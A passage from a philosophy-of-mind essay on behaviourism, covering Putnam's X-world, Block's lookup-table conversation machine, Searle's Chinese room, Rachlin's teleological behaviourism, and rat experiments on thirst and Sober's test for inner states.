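A behaviourist might answer that their small children still scream, which entitles us to speak of pain in such a community. So Putnam supposed that, after millions of years, the children are born speaking the language, knowing the multiplication table and sharing their parents' opinions about pain, so that nobody shows pain at any age. If an outsider converted one adult, who began to groan as we do and said that his pains were no worse than before, the behaviourist would presumably have to agree that the whole species could feel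 pain. Putnam thought it absurd that our right to attribute pain to everyone else should depend on whether that one man had ever lived.

The super-spartans still talk about pain, but the inhabitants of what Putnam called the X-world don't, and they pretend not to know the word. An X-worlder may think that he will scream if the pain goes on for another minute, and then that he mustn't, because it would disgrace his family. Nobody watching him would notice anything. If this story contains no hidden contradiction, then "he is in pain" alone implies nothing about his behaviour, not even what he will normally or probably do.

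Putnam argued that scientists could distinguish an X-worlder from someone who felt nothing, even though nobody could do so by watching. He was answering the objection that the story is empty because nobody could tell the difference. Suppose scientists detect a new kind of wave coming from human brains and discover a simple code that turns the waves into people's unspoken thoughts in English. If the same code turned the X-worlders' waves into fluent complaints about pain, chance would not be a plausible explanation. Astronomers reason in the same way when they conclude from lines in sunlight that the sun contains cadmium, although nobody has heated cadmium there to check. The conclusion about X-worlders would still be open to revision, because they might also give off a different kind of wave that decoded into gloating about how well their fake thoughts had fooled the Earthlings.

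Putnam's argument is very damaging to Hempel, and to anyone who limits a collective description to what an onlooker could see. It does less harm to Ryle, whose dispositions included what people silently tell themselves, since X-worlders tell themselves a great deal. Ryle could also point out that a vase packed in foam is still fragile, although it will not break if dropped. In the same way, the X-worlders are still disposed to scream, although their spartan code stops them. But if nobody could ever unpack the vase, we would still call it fragile because we know that it is glass, and so because of what it is like inside. It is hard to see what, other than what the X-worlders are like inside, could justify saying that they would scream if they gave up their code.

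Pain is also the easiest case for Putnam. We can easily imagine Ann being furious for years without showing it. We can't so easily imagine a skater who believes that the ice is thin but skates across the middle, lets his children do the same, has never had a thought about the ice and would be astonished to fall in. There seems to be no reason left to say that he believes it. "Pain" could therefore name something behind the behaviour even if "belief" is a collective description.

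### A machine that looks up its replies

In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the American philosopher Ned Block argued that cases like Putnam's leave one behaviourist view unrefuted, the view that a conversational partner is intelligent if it has the capacity to reply sensibly to whatever anyone says. A healthy man can pretend to have a toothache, but it is difficult to see how something with no intelligence at all could pretend perfectly to be intelligent. By "intelligent" Block meant able to think or reason, not cleverer than other people.

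The view comes from a test that the mathematician Alan Turing proposed in 1950, in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell them apart. Block left out the judge because people are easy to fool. In the 1960s the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum wrote a short program that imitated a psychiatrist by looking for key words. If someone typed that her father was afraid of everybody, the program might ask what else came to mind when she thought of her father. Weizenbaum's secretary asked him to leave the room so that she could talk to it in private. Block supposed, for the sake of argument, that behaviourists could define a sensible reply without relying on anyone's judgement.

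He then described a machine that meets this definition. English has a limited number of words, and nobody can type more than a certain amount in an hour, so two people could type only a finite number of different conversations in that time. An enormous team of programmers records every one in which the second speaker always makes sense, perhaps by imagining what Block's Aunt Bertha would say. When a judge types a sentence, the machine searches the recordings for conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and types out the next line. When the judge answers, the machine searches for conversations that begin with those three sentences, and so on until the hour is up.

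Block's machine can reply sensibly to anything, but he thought it had "the intelligence of a toaster". If it makes a good pun, that is because a programmer thought of the pun beforehand. Block compared it to a man who plays two chess grandmasters at once, copying each one's moves against the other. His games are brilliant, even though he may hardly know how to play. The philosopher Georges Rey told Block that somebody had done this.

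Block added that the machine would be just as stupid if its recordings had arisen by accident, without any programmers. In his view, it lacks intelligence because it only searches a list, not because its answers are copied. He concluded that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on the internal processes that produce it, and he called this doctrine psychologism.

Block thought that creatures built differently from us could be intelligent. He imagined that we trade with Martians, enjoy their films and publish in their journals, then learn that their minds work on quite different principles from ours. He thought it would be crude prejudice to call them unintelligent for this reason. Psychologism requires only that at least one way of producing sensible replies does not count as intelligent.

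### Whether the machine has to be possible

The machine could not exist in anything like our universe. Take a vocabulary of 10,000 words and count the possible strings of 100 words, which is less than a minute of talk. There are 10,000 choices for each word, so the number of strings is:

10,000¹⁰⁰ = (10⁴)¹⁰⁰ = 10⁴⁰⁰

The observable universe contains some 10⁸⁰ atoms, so even if each atom could store a whole string, the machine would need the atoms of 10³²⁰ universes. Most of the strings are nonsense, but leaving them out wouldn't help much, because a judge may type nonsense and the machine must have a reply ready.

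Block roughly estimated the number of possible hour-long conversations at 10¹⁵⁰⁰. Psychologists had put the number of grammatical twenty-word English sentences at about 10³⁰, and he guessed that 10¹⁵ of these made sense and that an hour's conversation would contain a hundred of them. The computer scientist Drew McDermott (2013) counted more carefully in *On The Claim That A Table-Lookup Program Could Pass The Turing Test*. He limited the judge to 500 characters at a time, made up almost entirely of common words, and still found about 10³⁶⁷ possible messages for a single turn. Over fifty turns, the total exceeds 10¹⁸⁰⁰⁰. McDermott also pointed out that the recordings would need pauses, since Aunt Bertha should take longer to divide 40,803 by 203 than to add 347 and 702.

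Block argued that none of this matters, because behaviourists had offered an account of what "intelligent" means, and a counterexample to a definition need not exist or even be physically possible. For example, we could refute the definition of a spinster as an unmarried woman under 200 by describing an unmarried woman of 1,000. Block also suggested that the machine might fit inside a head in a part of the universe where matter is infinitely divisible, but his argument does not depend on this.

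The defence depends on the assumption that the view is about meaning. Someone might instead propose, as a working principle for psychologists, that whatever talks sensibly is intelligent. Block replied that nobody had given any reason to think this principle would be useful in research. He added that a universe with room for his machine would need different laws of physics, but people in it could still have the same psychology as we do, so the principle couldn't be a law of human psychology either. This seems too quick, because a rule of thumb for judging the talkers we actually meet can be excellent even if it would fail in such a universe.

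Dennett suggested an amendment under which a system is intelligent if it gives sensible replies without needing a search that grows explosively as the conversation gets longer. Block pointed out that this abandons behaviourism, because it sets a condition on what happens inside the system. He also thought it might exclude people, since our own thinking may only delay such an explosion long enough to be practical.

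Dennett's later account of real patterns explains why the amendment is not arbitrary. Someone who knows Aunt Bertha well can describe how she talks in far fewer words than the machine has recordings. Her brain weighs little more than a kilogram, so it must use some such shortcut, while the machine uses none. But Bertha and the machine produce the same talk, so if "intelligent" describes only the talk, we have to apply it to both.

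McDermott raised a different objection, that the machine may be intelligent after all. Suppose scientists have written an ordinary program that models Aunt Bertha so well that we credit it with her intelligence. Programmers often speed up a program without changing its results, for example by replacing a loop that repeats an instruction three times with three copies of the instruction. McDermott showed that a long enough series of such changes would turn the model of Aunt Bertha into Block's list of replies, because the conversation must end after an hour. Nobody would have to think up the replies in advance, and no single change seems big enough to destroy the program's intelligence.

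Many small changes can add up to a large one, as when a man gradually loses his hair. These changes also move all the work from the time of the conversation to the time before it, and a pupil who reads out answers he worked out last week is not doing sums now. McDermott thinks such comparisons are unfair because they treat the part of the machine that does the looking up as if it were the person, and ignore the rest. He claims only that we cannot rule out the machine's intelligence without further argument, but even this weakens the case for saying that it has no more intelligence than a toaster.

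Behaviourists can also argue, as Hanoch Ben-Yami does in *Behaviorism and psychologism*, that Block's machine lacks intelligence because of its linguistic behaviour and not because of its inner processes. This view is attractive partly because the machine will talk about rain but never fetch an umbrella. Block had anticipated complaints about a machine that only types. He argued that a creature could be intelligent even if its eyes registered only a limited number of different pictures, like the frames of a film. Programmers could then list every series of sights and sounds that a robot might meet in a lifetime, with a suitable movement for each. The list would be vastly longer, but the robot could act as well as talk.

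### The simulated storm

John Searle (1980), in *Minds, brains, and programs*, argued against a broader claim, that any computer has a mind if it runs the right program. He imagined himself in a locked room with a rule book, written in English, for answering one set of Chinese symbols with another. People outside pass in questions in Chinese, and the answers he passes back are as good as a native speaker's, yet he understands no Chinese. Since he does what a computer does when it runs a program, Searle concluded that running a program is not enough for understanding. His remark about the simulated rainstorm answered people who insist that a computer that simulates understanding must really understand.

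Dennett and the computer scientist Douglas Hofstadter, who reprinted Searle's paper with a hostile commentary in 1981, have replied that some things are real even when simulated. A program that simulates a clerk adding 347 and 702 really does add them, and gets 1,049. A program that simulates a chess player can beat someone at chess. A glider on a computer screen is as much a glider as one on squared paper. Searle's example therefore works only if understanding is more like rain than like arithmetic, which the example can't show.

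Searle and Dennett were still arguing about this in The New York Review of Books in 1995. Dennett complained that Searle had repeated the story of the room for fifteen years without answering his critics in detail. Searle denied this, and said that Dennett assumed that a system which behaves as if it had mental states must have them, which the story was meant to challenge. Searle seems to be right on this point, but Dennett's side can fairly say that Searle assumes the opposite when he chooses a storm for his comparison.

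The comparison between mind and weather can therefore be used both for and against the collective view. Its defenders can say that storms are real and are nothing more than air and water. But the material matters a great deal to a storm, since a forecaster's program can get every number about it right without moving any air. If the mind is like weather in this respect, a machine could produce all the right words and still have no mind. If the mind is instead only a pattern in what a person says and does, a machine that reproduced the whole pattern would have a mind.

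The forecaster's program, however, only describes wet streets, whereas a robot Ann would slam a real door. A fairer comparison for the robot is a storm made on a film set with hoses and wind machines. The actors get wet, but a meteorologist would still say that this was no storm, because no vapour is condensing to keep the wind going, and everything stops when the technicians turn off the pumps. Block would probably object to a robot that worked from a list for the same reason, since it produces the right effects in the wrong way. The difference hardly matters to the actors unless they want to predict how long the rain will last.

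Another of Block's imaginary machines calculates the path of every particle in a philosopher's body and controls a robot that types whatever she would have typed. Block thought the machine would only be imitating philosophy, though he admitted he had not fully argued for this. But if the robot types a valid argument, the argument is as valid as hers. It is far less clear that calculating her particles would produce any enjoyment, even if she is enjoying herself. Some of what we call mental could be like arithmetic and some like rain. Ann's anger may include both, since she is working out how to refuse her brother a lift while her heart pounds.

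### Rachlin's long patterns

In *The Escape of the Mind*, Howard Rachlin (2014) held that mental words describe what people do over months and years, a theory he called teleological behaviourism. He added that we learn nothing about our minds from introspection, however certain we feel about it. On his theory, an hour of conversation is not much evidence of a mind. If Ann is angry and shouts for two minutes, an actor can shout the same words in the same tone, and nobody could tell them apart by their behaviour during that time. But the actor will be cheerful at supper and will give Ann's brother a lift, so his shouting belongs to a different pattern of behaviour, and only Ann's pattern is anger.

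Searle had said that brain activity is related to experience as a piston's molecules are to its solidity. Rachlin, in *Our Overt Behavior Makes Us Human*, a 2012 reply to his critics, thought this almost right, but said Searle should have put behaviour in place of brain activity. A mind would then be related to a person's acts as a melody is to its notes. Rachlin regarded these patterns of acts as at least as real as the acts themselves, so he was not an eliminativist. He considered the word "consciousness" extremely useful, and wanted only to stop psychologists using introspection as a research method.

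Rachlin also differed from Ryle in counting only overt behaviour. He agreed that people talk to themselves and picture things silently, but he thought this was part of the mechanism that organises behaviour, not thinking or imagining itself. One reason he gave was that natural selection favours animals for what they do, and affects their nerves only through that. Another was that people who ask how we are feeling want to know how we are likely to treat them, and a report on our nerves or inner speech would be a poor guide to that. On Rachlin's account, if Ann says "I am angry", she is predicting her own behaviour from what she has done in similar circumstances. She may be wrong, and someone who has watched her more closely may know better.

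In *Teleological behaviourism or what it means to imagine a lion*, Rachlin applied this to his own family. When his daughter asked why he never told her that he loved her, he replied that she should know it from his behaviour. He offered to say "You love me" instead, since he had observed plenty of evidence for that.

In Rachlin's theory, a pattern of behaviour can explain the acts that belong to it. He used Aristotle's notion of a final cause, which is roughly what something is for. A carpenter hammers in a nail to fasten a board, fastens the board to lay a floor, and lays the floor to build a house. Each larger activity explains why he does the smaller one, while his nerves and muscles explain how. This explanation works if the house gets built. If the carpenter goes bankrupt after the first board, there is no house-building for the nail to be part of, yet he hammered it in for the same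 reason. We would normally say that he intended to build a house, but Rachlin has to find that intention in what the carpenter had already done, such as buying the land and ordering the timber.

Putnam's super-spartans present no great problem for Rachlin, since they talk about their pains and have spent years learning to hide them. But X-worlders show no pattern of pain, so Rachlin would have to say that they have no pain. His own football example suggests that he would accept this. In the far future, players leave their brains in the locker room, safe from concussion, and the brains control the bodies by radio. When a player breaks a leg and writhes on the field, Rachlin says that the pain is in the writhing, and that the brain contains only the mechanism for it. The person on the field does seem to be the one who needs help, but this does not show that the pain is the writhing, because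 a player who lies still may need help just as badly.

There are real people in roughly the position of an X-worlder. Occasionally a patient regains consciousness during an operation while a muscle-relaxing drug prevents any movement. If the patient describes the pain afterwards, Rachlin can treat the description as part of the pattern of behaviour. If the patient dies during the operation, there is no later behaviour. Rachlin could then deny that there was any pain, which is very hard to believe, or he could appeal to what the patient would have said. The second option relies on a disposition, so he would have adopted Ryle's view.

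Block's typing machine is an easier case for Rachlin. It can talk for an hour but never eats, keeps a promise or loses its temper, so its behaviour resembles a person's only briefly. Rachlin can't say this about the robot with a list for an entire lifetime. He considered a similar case, in which a spouse of fifty years confesses on her deathbed to being a robot from a factory. He wrote that he would not be disappointed, and that her consciousness "must have been that of a normal human being, by definition". So a longer test postpones the disagreement with Block but doesn't remove it. One of Rachlin's reasons was moral. He thought that if we let ourselves say that somebody who behaves perfectly normally might lack real consciousness, we encourage racism and other prejudice. This is a good reason to be careful about what we say, but it doesn't show that the robot feels anything.

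Rachlin can agree with Searle that a program simulating Ann on a screen is not angry, because it has no brother to shout at and no door to slam. He cares about how a creature deals with the world around it. By that standard, the storm on the film set would be closer to a real one than the storm in the forecaster's computer.

According to *No Intentions in the Brain* (2019), followers of Wittgenstein could object to theories of this kind that if an intention is a pattern spread over time and space, it no longer belongs to the person in any meaningful sense. The objection is not very convincing as it stands, since a dance is also spread over time and space but still belongs to the dancer. Timing is a more serious problem. Suppose that a bus kills Ann five minutes after she slams the door. Slamming the door is like a single note, which could begin many different tunes, or perhaps none if the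 pianist stops there. If Ann had been calm until that evening, Rachlin has little basis for saying that she died angry, however certain her brother is.

Rachlin's theory also fits quieter states of mind awkwardly. He asks which of two people is imagining a lion, one who closes her eyes and describes its mane, or one who runs screaming from the room. He thinks it is clearly the one who runs, because imagining a thing means behaving as if it were there, and the other is only imagining a film of a lion. Most English speakers would say that both are imagining a lion and that one of them is frightened. Rachlin would not have thought this a serious problem, since he judged a theory of the mind by whether it leads to useful research. He wrote that his theory would fail if it did not improve techniques for changing behaviour, not if it contradicted a philosopher's certainties.

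### What an imagined case can prove

A claim about meaning has to fit every case that speakers could describe without contradicting themselves. So if the story of the X-world makes sense, "pain" does not mean a kind of behaviour, even though there are no X-worlders. Such stories were therefore effective against the logical behaviourists, who had made claims about meaning, but they are less effective against Rachlin, who was willing to change what people mean by such words.

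Even so, it is easy to misjudge whether a story makes sense. Philosophers used to teach their students that the story of everything in the universe doubling in size overnight only sounds meaningful, since nobody could notice the change. Putnam pointed out that people would notice. If the speed of light had stayed the same, for example, light would seem to travel at half its usual speed the next morning.

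Our reactions to imaginary machines are unreliable. Block described a robot with an army of people in place of a brain, each doing a tiny part of the work, and found it absurd that it could have a mind. William Lycan replied that if we shrank to the size of a molecule and stood inside somebody's brain, we would see only molecules bouncing about, and it would seem just as absurd that they had anything to do with experience, although they do. Block granted that such intuitions are easy to manipulate, and changed his example so that one person did all the work. The same doubt applies to zombies, imaginary creatures that behave exactly as we do but feel nothing.

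As with lightning, the meaning of a word may leave out what the thing it refers to consists of. The X-world could therefore be an intelligible story even if human pain were some pattern of activity that the story omits. Some philosophers, following Saul Kripke, would object that if pain were a certain kind of behaviour, it could not exist without that behaviour in any possible world, so the mere possibility of an X-world refutes the theory. But for this objection to work, we need to know that the X-world is possible, not merely that we can imagine it. We can imagine lightning without electricity, but that does not make it possible.

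Block's verdict on his machine depends partly on such facts. He admitted that he wasn't sure what he would say if scientists found that people also choose their remarks by searching a list, and that on some theories of meaning he would then have to call the machine intelligent, because "intelligent" refers to whatever goes on in us. He compared the question to asking an atheist what he would say if he turned out to be God. He was confident that people do not work like his machine, but his evidence came from common sense and experiments in psychology, not from the thought experiment. Actual programs that hold long conversations don't work like it either, since they compute their replies instead of finding whole conversations on a list.

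The neighbour could hear all these thought experiments and learn nothing new about Ann. He already knows that people sometimes hide their anger and sometimes fake it, and in both cases he finds out by waiting to see what they do next. The thought experiments give him a reason not to define "angry" as the behaviour he has seen, but they can't show whether Ann's anger is a state inside her, or whether knowing about it would help him predict anything he couldn't predict from the quarrel and the slammed door.

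## Animal experiments on whether an inner state adds to prediction

Psychologists have used animals, particularly rats, to ask whether someone who knows what has happened to an animal can predict its behaviour any better by supposing that it is in some inner state. Experimenters can put animals in similar situations many times and count how often they respond in a given way, whereas nobody can repeat the quarrel in Ann's kitchen to see how often she refuses her brother a lift. With a simple state such as thirst, experimenters can also control most of what happens beforehand.

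### Skinner's shortcut

In *Science and Human Behavior* (1953), B. F. Skinner argued that supposing an inner state does not help to predict behaviour. He described explanation by inner states as a chain with three links. Something happens to the animal, such as a day without water; this makes it thirsty; and thirst makes it drink. If a day without water always produces the same thirst, and that thirst always produces the same drinking, then a psychologist who knows how drinking depends on hours without water can leave thirst out.

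Skinner said his objection to inner states was "not that they do not exist" but that they are irrelevant to working out how behaviour depends on circumstances. Psychologists in his day could rarely observe thirst directly. If they inferred it from a rat's drinking, they could not then use it to explain the drinking. If they inferred it from the rat having gone without water, they were still relying on the rat's history. They could not alter thirst directly either, but had to withhold water, feed the rat salt or make it sweat, so they still had to learn how each of these affects drinking.

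Skinner was especially scathing about the word "mind". People say that a professor went to the wrong classroom because his mind was absent, or that he forgot to set the reading because it slipped his mind. Skinner thought that people invent such minds on the spot and give them just the properties that the behaviour seems to require.

Skinner accepted that direct information about the middle link would be useful, because it would describe the animal's present condition. Someone who could measure thirst would not need to know when the animal last drank. Physiologists can now do something close to this. Rhesus monkeys start to drink when their blood plasma becomes about 2.3% more concentrated than usual, and a day without water makes it 5.8% more concentrated. A blood sample from an unfamiliar monkey is therefore a good guide to whether it will drink. Skinner also allowed that the chain might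 have a "weak spot", where one link does not fix the next. He said little more about this, although his argument depends on the chain having no weak spot.

### Three causes and three effects

Skinner's chain has one cause and one kind of behaviour. The American psychologist Neal Miller considered several of each. An experimenter can make a rat thirsty by withholding water, feeding it dry food or injecting it with salt solution. She can then measure how much it drinks, how fast it presses a bar to get water, and how much bitter quinine she must add to the water before the rat refuses it. To predict the behaviour without an inner state, she needs a separate link from each cause to each effect, nine in all. If all three causes act on thirst, and thirst acts on all three kinds of behaviour, she needs only six. In general, there are m × n separate links between m causes and n effects, or m + n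 if they all run through one state.

| Causes | Effects | Separate links | Links through one state |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 2 | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| 3 | 3 | 9 | 6 |
| 10 | 10 | 100 | 20 |

So Skinner chose the case in which an inner state looks most wasteful.

Miller's count does not show that such a state exists. Parsimony can also favour Skinner. Epstein (1984), in *The Principle of Parsimony and Some Applications in Psychology*, used it to argue against explaining complex behaviour by cognitive processes. Epstein's principle favours shorter theories, but also theories that refer to things we can observe, and Miller's six links run through something we cannot observe. A follower of Skinner could also accept the six links and treat "thirst" as a summary term, like Hull's "habit strength".

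The diagram with six links does rule some things out, however. Suppose for simplicity that a treatment's effect on a behaviour is the strength of its link to thirst multiplied by the strength of the link from thirst to that behaviour. Then if a day without water raises drinking twice as much as a salt injection does, it must also raise bar-pressing and quinine tolerance twice as much. Nine separate links would allow any pattern. Even without that assumption, two treatments that make rats drink the same amount should have made them equally thirsty, so the rats should also press the bar equally fast and tolerate equally bitter water.

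### Whether the measures of thirst agree

Some of Miller's results fit this. In 1957 he and two colleagues gave thirsty rats water either by mouth or through a tube into the stomach. Water by mouth reduced thirst more than the same amount through the tube, as measured both by how much the rats then drank and by how much they pressed a bar.

Miller's work on hunger was less encouraging. In 1950 he, Clark Bailey and James Stevenson damaged part of the hypothalamus in a group of rats. This region at the base of the brain helps to regulate eating. The rats ate far more than normal when food was in front of them, but they worked less for food, and bitter quinine put them off more easily. The operation had made them hungrier judging by how much they ate, but less hungry judging by the other two measures. Miller also found that as normal rats go longer without food, the amount they eat stops rising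 before their bar-pressing does, perhaps because a stomach can hold only so much.

*Tolerance for quinine under cholinergic versus deprivation induced thirst* describes a 1973 experiment that comes close to directly testing whether thirst is a single state. The researchers made some animals thirsty by withholding water and others with a drug that acts on the brain's receptors for acetylcholine, a chemical that carries signals between nerve cells. They matched the animals for how much water they drank in separate tests. When offered quinine solution ten minutes after the drug was given, the drugged animals accepted significantly weaker solutions than the deprived ones, but after 25 minutes the difference was no longer significant. The drug may have needed longer to make the animals fully thirsty, in which case a single state could still underlie both measures. It may also have affected how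 they reacted to a bitter taste.

Similarly, Beck and Ellis, in *Sucrose reinforcement thresholds for hungry, thirsty, and non-deprived rats*, report that thirsty rats prefer sugar water to plain water in brief tests but don't press a bar more for it than for plain water. Whether a thirsty rat likes sugar water therefore depends on which measure we use.

The fullest figures come from Verplanck and Hayes (1953), in *Eating and drinking as a function of maintenance schedule*. They treated "drive", the general word for states like hunger and thirst, as a summary term. Each of their twelve rats spent 21 hours with food and water, food only, water only, or neither. The rat then had neither for half an hour, before the experimenters offered it food, water or both for an hour and weighed what it took. Every rat spent five days on each of the twelve combinations. The table shows the average intake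 in grams during the test hour.

| Before the test, the rat had | Food eaten, food alone on offer | Food eaten, both on offer | Water drunk, water alone on offer | Water drunk, both on offer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Food and water | 2.5 | 3.6 | 3.2 | 4.8 |
| Food but no water | 1.1 | 5.6 | 14.0 | 15.9 |
| Water but no food | 7.0 | 8.7 | 1.1 | 7.3 |
| Neither | 6.0 | 9.0 | 4.2 | 10.1 |

Rats deprived of water for 21 hours ate almost nothing when offered only dry food, so they did not seem hungry. When they were given water with the food, they ate more than rats that had not been deprived. They were short of food because they had eaten only 57% as much as usual during the 21 hours. Similarly, rats deprived of food had drunk only 41% as much as usual.

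The number of hours without water was also a poor guide to how much a rat would drink. When offered water alone, rats that had gone without both food and water drank 4.2 grams, while rats that had gone without water but had food drank 14 grams. Hunger seems to suppress drinking, and dry food makes rats need more water. In another experiment, 48 rats went 21 hours without food. Those that then ate dry food for an hour without water drank 10.6 grams in the next hour, while those that had neither food nor water for that hour drank 1.4 grams. Toates (2011), in *Homeostasis and drinking*, adds that animals drink not only to replace lost water but also in response to cues connected with eating, the time since they last drank and whether water is available.

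A diagram in which every cause acts on one quantity called thirst cannot explain this. The diagram needs at least a second quantity, hunger, and links between the two. Physiologists have also found more than one state behind thirst. After a day without water, a monkey has less water in its cells and less fluid in its blood, and both changes can make animals drink. "Thirst" may be less like temperature than like "good weather", which covers warmth, dryness and calm because they often occur together.

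This is as much a problem for a summary term as for an inner state. Anyone who uses "thirst" to sum up drinking, bar-pressing and tolerance of quinine assumes that they rise and fall together, but they do so only roughly. An account in terms of dispositions works better, because it can specify the circumstances. A rat that ignores a bowl of water may still be disposed to drink if someone puts food beside it.

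### Sober's test

So far, a follower of Skinner could treat every link as a relation between circumstances and behaviour, however complicated. In *Black box inference* (1998), the American philosopher Elliott Sober proposed an empirical test of whether such relations are enough, comparing models with and without an inner variable. The test keeps the circumstances the same and checks whether two kinds of behaviour are still correlated.

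Suppose experimenters treat all their rats in exactly the same way, and this treatment makes half the rats thirsty. A thirsty rat has a probability of 0.9 of pressing a bar for water and, separately, a probability of 0.9 of drinking bitter water. For a rat that is not thirsty, each probability is 0.1. The probability that a rat does both is then:

thirsty and does both: 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.405

not thirsty but does both: 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.005

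total: 0.41

Now suppose there is no thirst, and the treatment acts on each kind of behaviour through its own link. Half the rats still press the bar and half still drink the bitter water, but whether a rat does one has no bearing on whether it does the other. The probability that a rat does both is 0.5 × 0.5, or 0.25, so out of a hundred rats we would expect about 25 to do both, 25 to do neither and 50 to do just one. If there is a state of thirst, we would expect 41 to do both, 41 to do neither and only 18 to do just one. An experimenter could tell these results apart without observing thirst.

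Philosophers describe the difference in terms of screening off. One factor screens off a second from a third if, once we know the first, knowing the second doesn't help us predict the third. If there are only separate links, the treatment screens off bar-pressing from drinking. Once we know how the experimenters treated a rat, learning that it pressed the bar doesn't change the probability that it will drink the bitter water. If there is a state of thirst, learning that the rat pressed the bar raises that probability from 0.5 to 0.41 ÷ 0.5, or 0.82. If we could observe thirst directly, learning about the bar-pressing wouldn't improve the prediction, since knowing that the rat was thirsty would already give a probability of 0.9.

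More generally, let s be the proportion of animals in the inner state, a and b the probabilities of one response with and without it, and c and d the same for the other response. The inner state then raises the probability that both responses occur together by:

s × (1 − s) × (a − b) × (c − d)

In the example, the extra probability is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.8, or 0.16, the difference between 0.41 and 0.25. If the treatment always or never produces the state, s is 1 or 0 and the extra probability is zero. Skinner had this case in mind, where the circumstances fix the inner state, and his argument is right about it. Sober's test works only where the treatment produces the state some of the time.

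The formula also shows that an experimenter could easily miss the effect by depriving the rats of water for too long. Skinner remarked that a horse that has gone without water for long enough is certain to drink. If 95 in 100 rats are thirsty, the extra probability is only about 0.03. Moderate deprivation would be a much better test, because it leaves some of the rats thirsty and others not.

The neighbour is in a similar position with Ann. He knows that her brother insulted her, but some people shrug off an insult. If he then hears the door slam, he has good reason to think that she will refuse her brother a lift, and we would naturally say he has learned that she is angry. But he could make the same prediction without the word "angry" if he had a rule that people who slam doors after an insult tend to refuse lifts. This rule relates one behaviour to another and does not mention an inner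 state.

The number of such rules grows quickly, though. Listing the probability of every combination of ten yes-or-no responses, under a single set of circumstances, takes 1,023 independent numbers. A model with one inner state that is either present or absent needs only 21: the probability of the state, and the probability of each response with and without it. The model also makes predictions that could be wrong. In Sober's example, a third response with the same probabilities as the others should have a probability of 0.89 in a rat that has already given two, and 0.5 in a rat that has given one but failed to give the other. If the observed counts matched these predictions, "thirsty" would at least describe a real pattern in Dennett's sense.

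### The behaviour analysts' replies

In his book *Ockham's Razors*, Sober argued that this kind of evidence could refute Skinner's view that circumstances alone account for how likely an animal is to do what it has learned to do. Smith (2017) agreed in *The epistemologies of parsimony*, a review of the book in a journal for behaviour analysts, the psychologists who work in Skinner's tradition. But Sober's experiment was imaginary, and Smith wrote that behaviour analysts would want real data, no doubt from animals. Smith added that their research programme does not depend on Skinner's view being true. This seems reasonable, since someone can study how rewards change behaviour without claiming that nothing else matters.

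Moore (2013), in *Mentalism as a Radical Behaviorist Views It*, objects to inner variables on different grounds. Moore counts Miller's school as mentalists even though they defined their inner variables by things they could observe, and objects that their explanations focus on the properties of something unobserved between stimulus and response rather than on how behaviour depends on circumstances. Sober's test does not answer this objection, which is partly about what psychologists ought to study.

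Behaviour analysts avoid talking about thirst, but their own middle term, "response strength", raises the same question. *Reconceptualizing the Interaction of Behavior and Environment* describes an experiment that assessed strength in pigeons both by how fast the birds responded and by how well their responding held up when conditions changed. *On the “Strength” of Behavior* objects that people who start by using the term as a description often go on to use it as an explanation, and that as a description it has no obvious advantage over "rate". It also notes that one defender of the term, Palmer, explicitly treats response strength as a hypothetical construct.

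### Causes the experimenter missed

Even if an experimenter finds that 41 rats in a hundred give both responses, the explanation might lie outside the rats. If the laboratory is hot on half the days, and each response has a probability of 0.9 on hot days and 0.1 on cool ones, the total again comes to 41 in a hundred without any inner state. Laboratory temperatures do vary. Verplanck and Hayes kept their rats in a small room with a heater, and over ten weeks the temperature still ranged from about 17 to 24 °C. Rats also differ in weight, age and past experience.

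Sober's reasoning draws on Reichenbach's principle that if two events occur together more often than expected by chance, either one causes the other or both have a common cause. Sober (2000), in *Evolution and the Problem of Other Minds*, considers the principle generally reasonable but says it has exceptions, including some from quantum mechanics. Sober also gives the example of sea levels in Venice and bread prices in Britain, which have both risen over the centuries for unrelated reasons. Similarly, if rats drink more each week because they are growing and press a bar more each week because they are getting used to it, drinking and pressing will go together in records from the whole period. One response can also affect the other, since a rat that has just drunk its fill has less reason to press the bar.

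Experimenters can deal with much of this by keeping conditions in the room constant, comparing rats on the same day and varying the order of the tests. But if behaviour analysts reply to every correlation that some unnoticed circumstance must explain it, no experiment could show that they were wrong. They need to name the circumstance so that someone can hold it fixed and repeat the test.

Melis and colleagues found that chimpanzees stealing food preferred to reach through an opaque tunnel rather than a transparent one, and to use a quiet trapdoor rather than a noisy one. The chimpanzees might have understood what a rival could see and hear, or they might have learned separately that covered places and silence lead to successful thefts. Sober suggested giving the same chimpanzees both tasks close together. If they think about what a rival notices, those that choose the opaque tunnel should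 be more likely to choose the quiet trapdoor. If they follow separate rules, their choice in one task should not help predict their choice in the other.

Andrews (2016), in *Snipping or Editing?*, objected that both kinds of chimpanzee might connect the tasks. A chimpanzee could have the single idea of being detected without any idea of a mind that does the detecting, since things without minds, such as litmus paper, can detect too. Chimpanzees that live in groups would learn about being seen and being heard from the same encounters, whether or not they thought about minds. If Andrews is right, a correlation would show that something connects the two choices, but not what kind of thing it is.

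The dispute does not bear directly on Skinner's argument either, because both sides already assume that the chimpanzees have beliefs about their rivals' behaviour. The same goes for the rats. Finding 41 in a hundred would be evidence of something in them that the treatment had not determined. It might be the concentration of their blood, a feeling, or a disposition to seek water that only some had acquired. Ryle could accept the result as long as nobody insisted that the disposition was also a hidden event. Researchers have applied similar reasoning to people's answers to questionnaires and, recently, to those of language models.

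### Rats in a maze without food

Edward Tolman, an American psychologist who studied how rats find their way through mazes, made inner variables respectable among behaviourists. Skinner had used the term "third variables" for conditions other than the stimulus that affect a reflex, and Tolman called them "intervening". Skinner thought the two traditions may have diverged at this point, according to a remark quoted in the B. F. Skinner Foundation's *Recent Issues. Chapter 10*. *Mediated Generalization and Stimulus Equivalence* describes how behaviourists who had tried to explain everything by links between stimulus and response added variables of this kind when those links could not easily explain experimental results.

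Tolman and C. H. Honzik published the best-known result of this sort in 1930. They ran hungry rats once a day through a maze with fourteen junctions, each with one dead-end arm, and counted each rat's wrong turns. One group found food at the end of the maze every day, and its errors fell steadily. A second group never found food there and improved only a little. A third group found no food until the eleventh day. The next day, its errors fell to about the level of the first group's.

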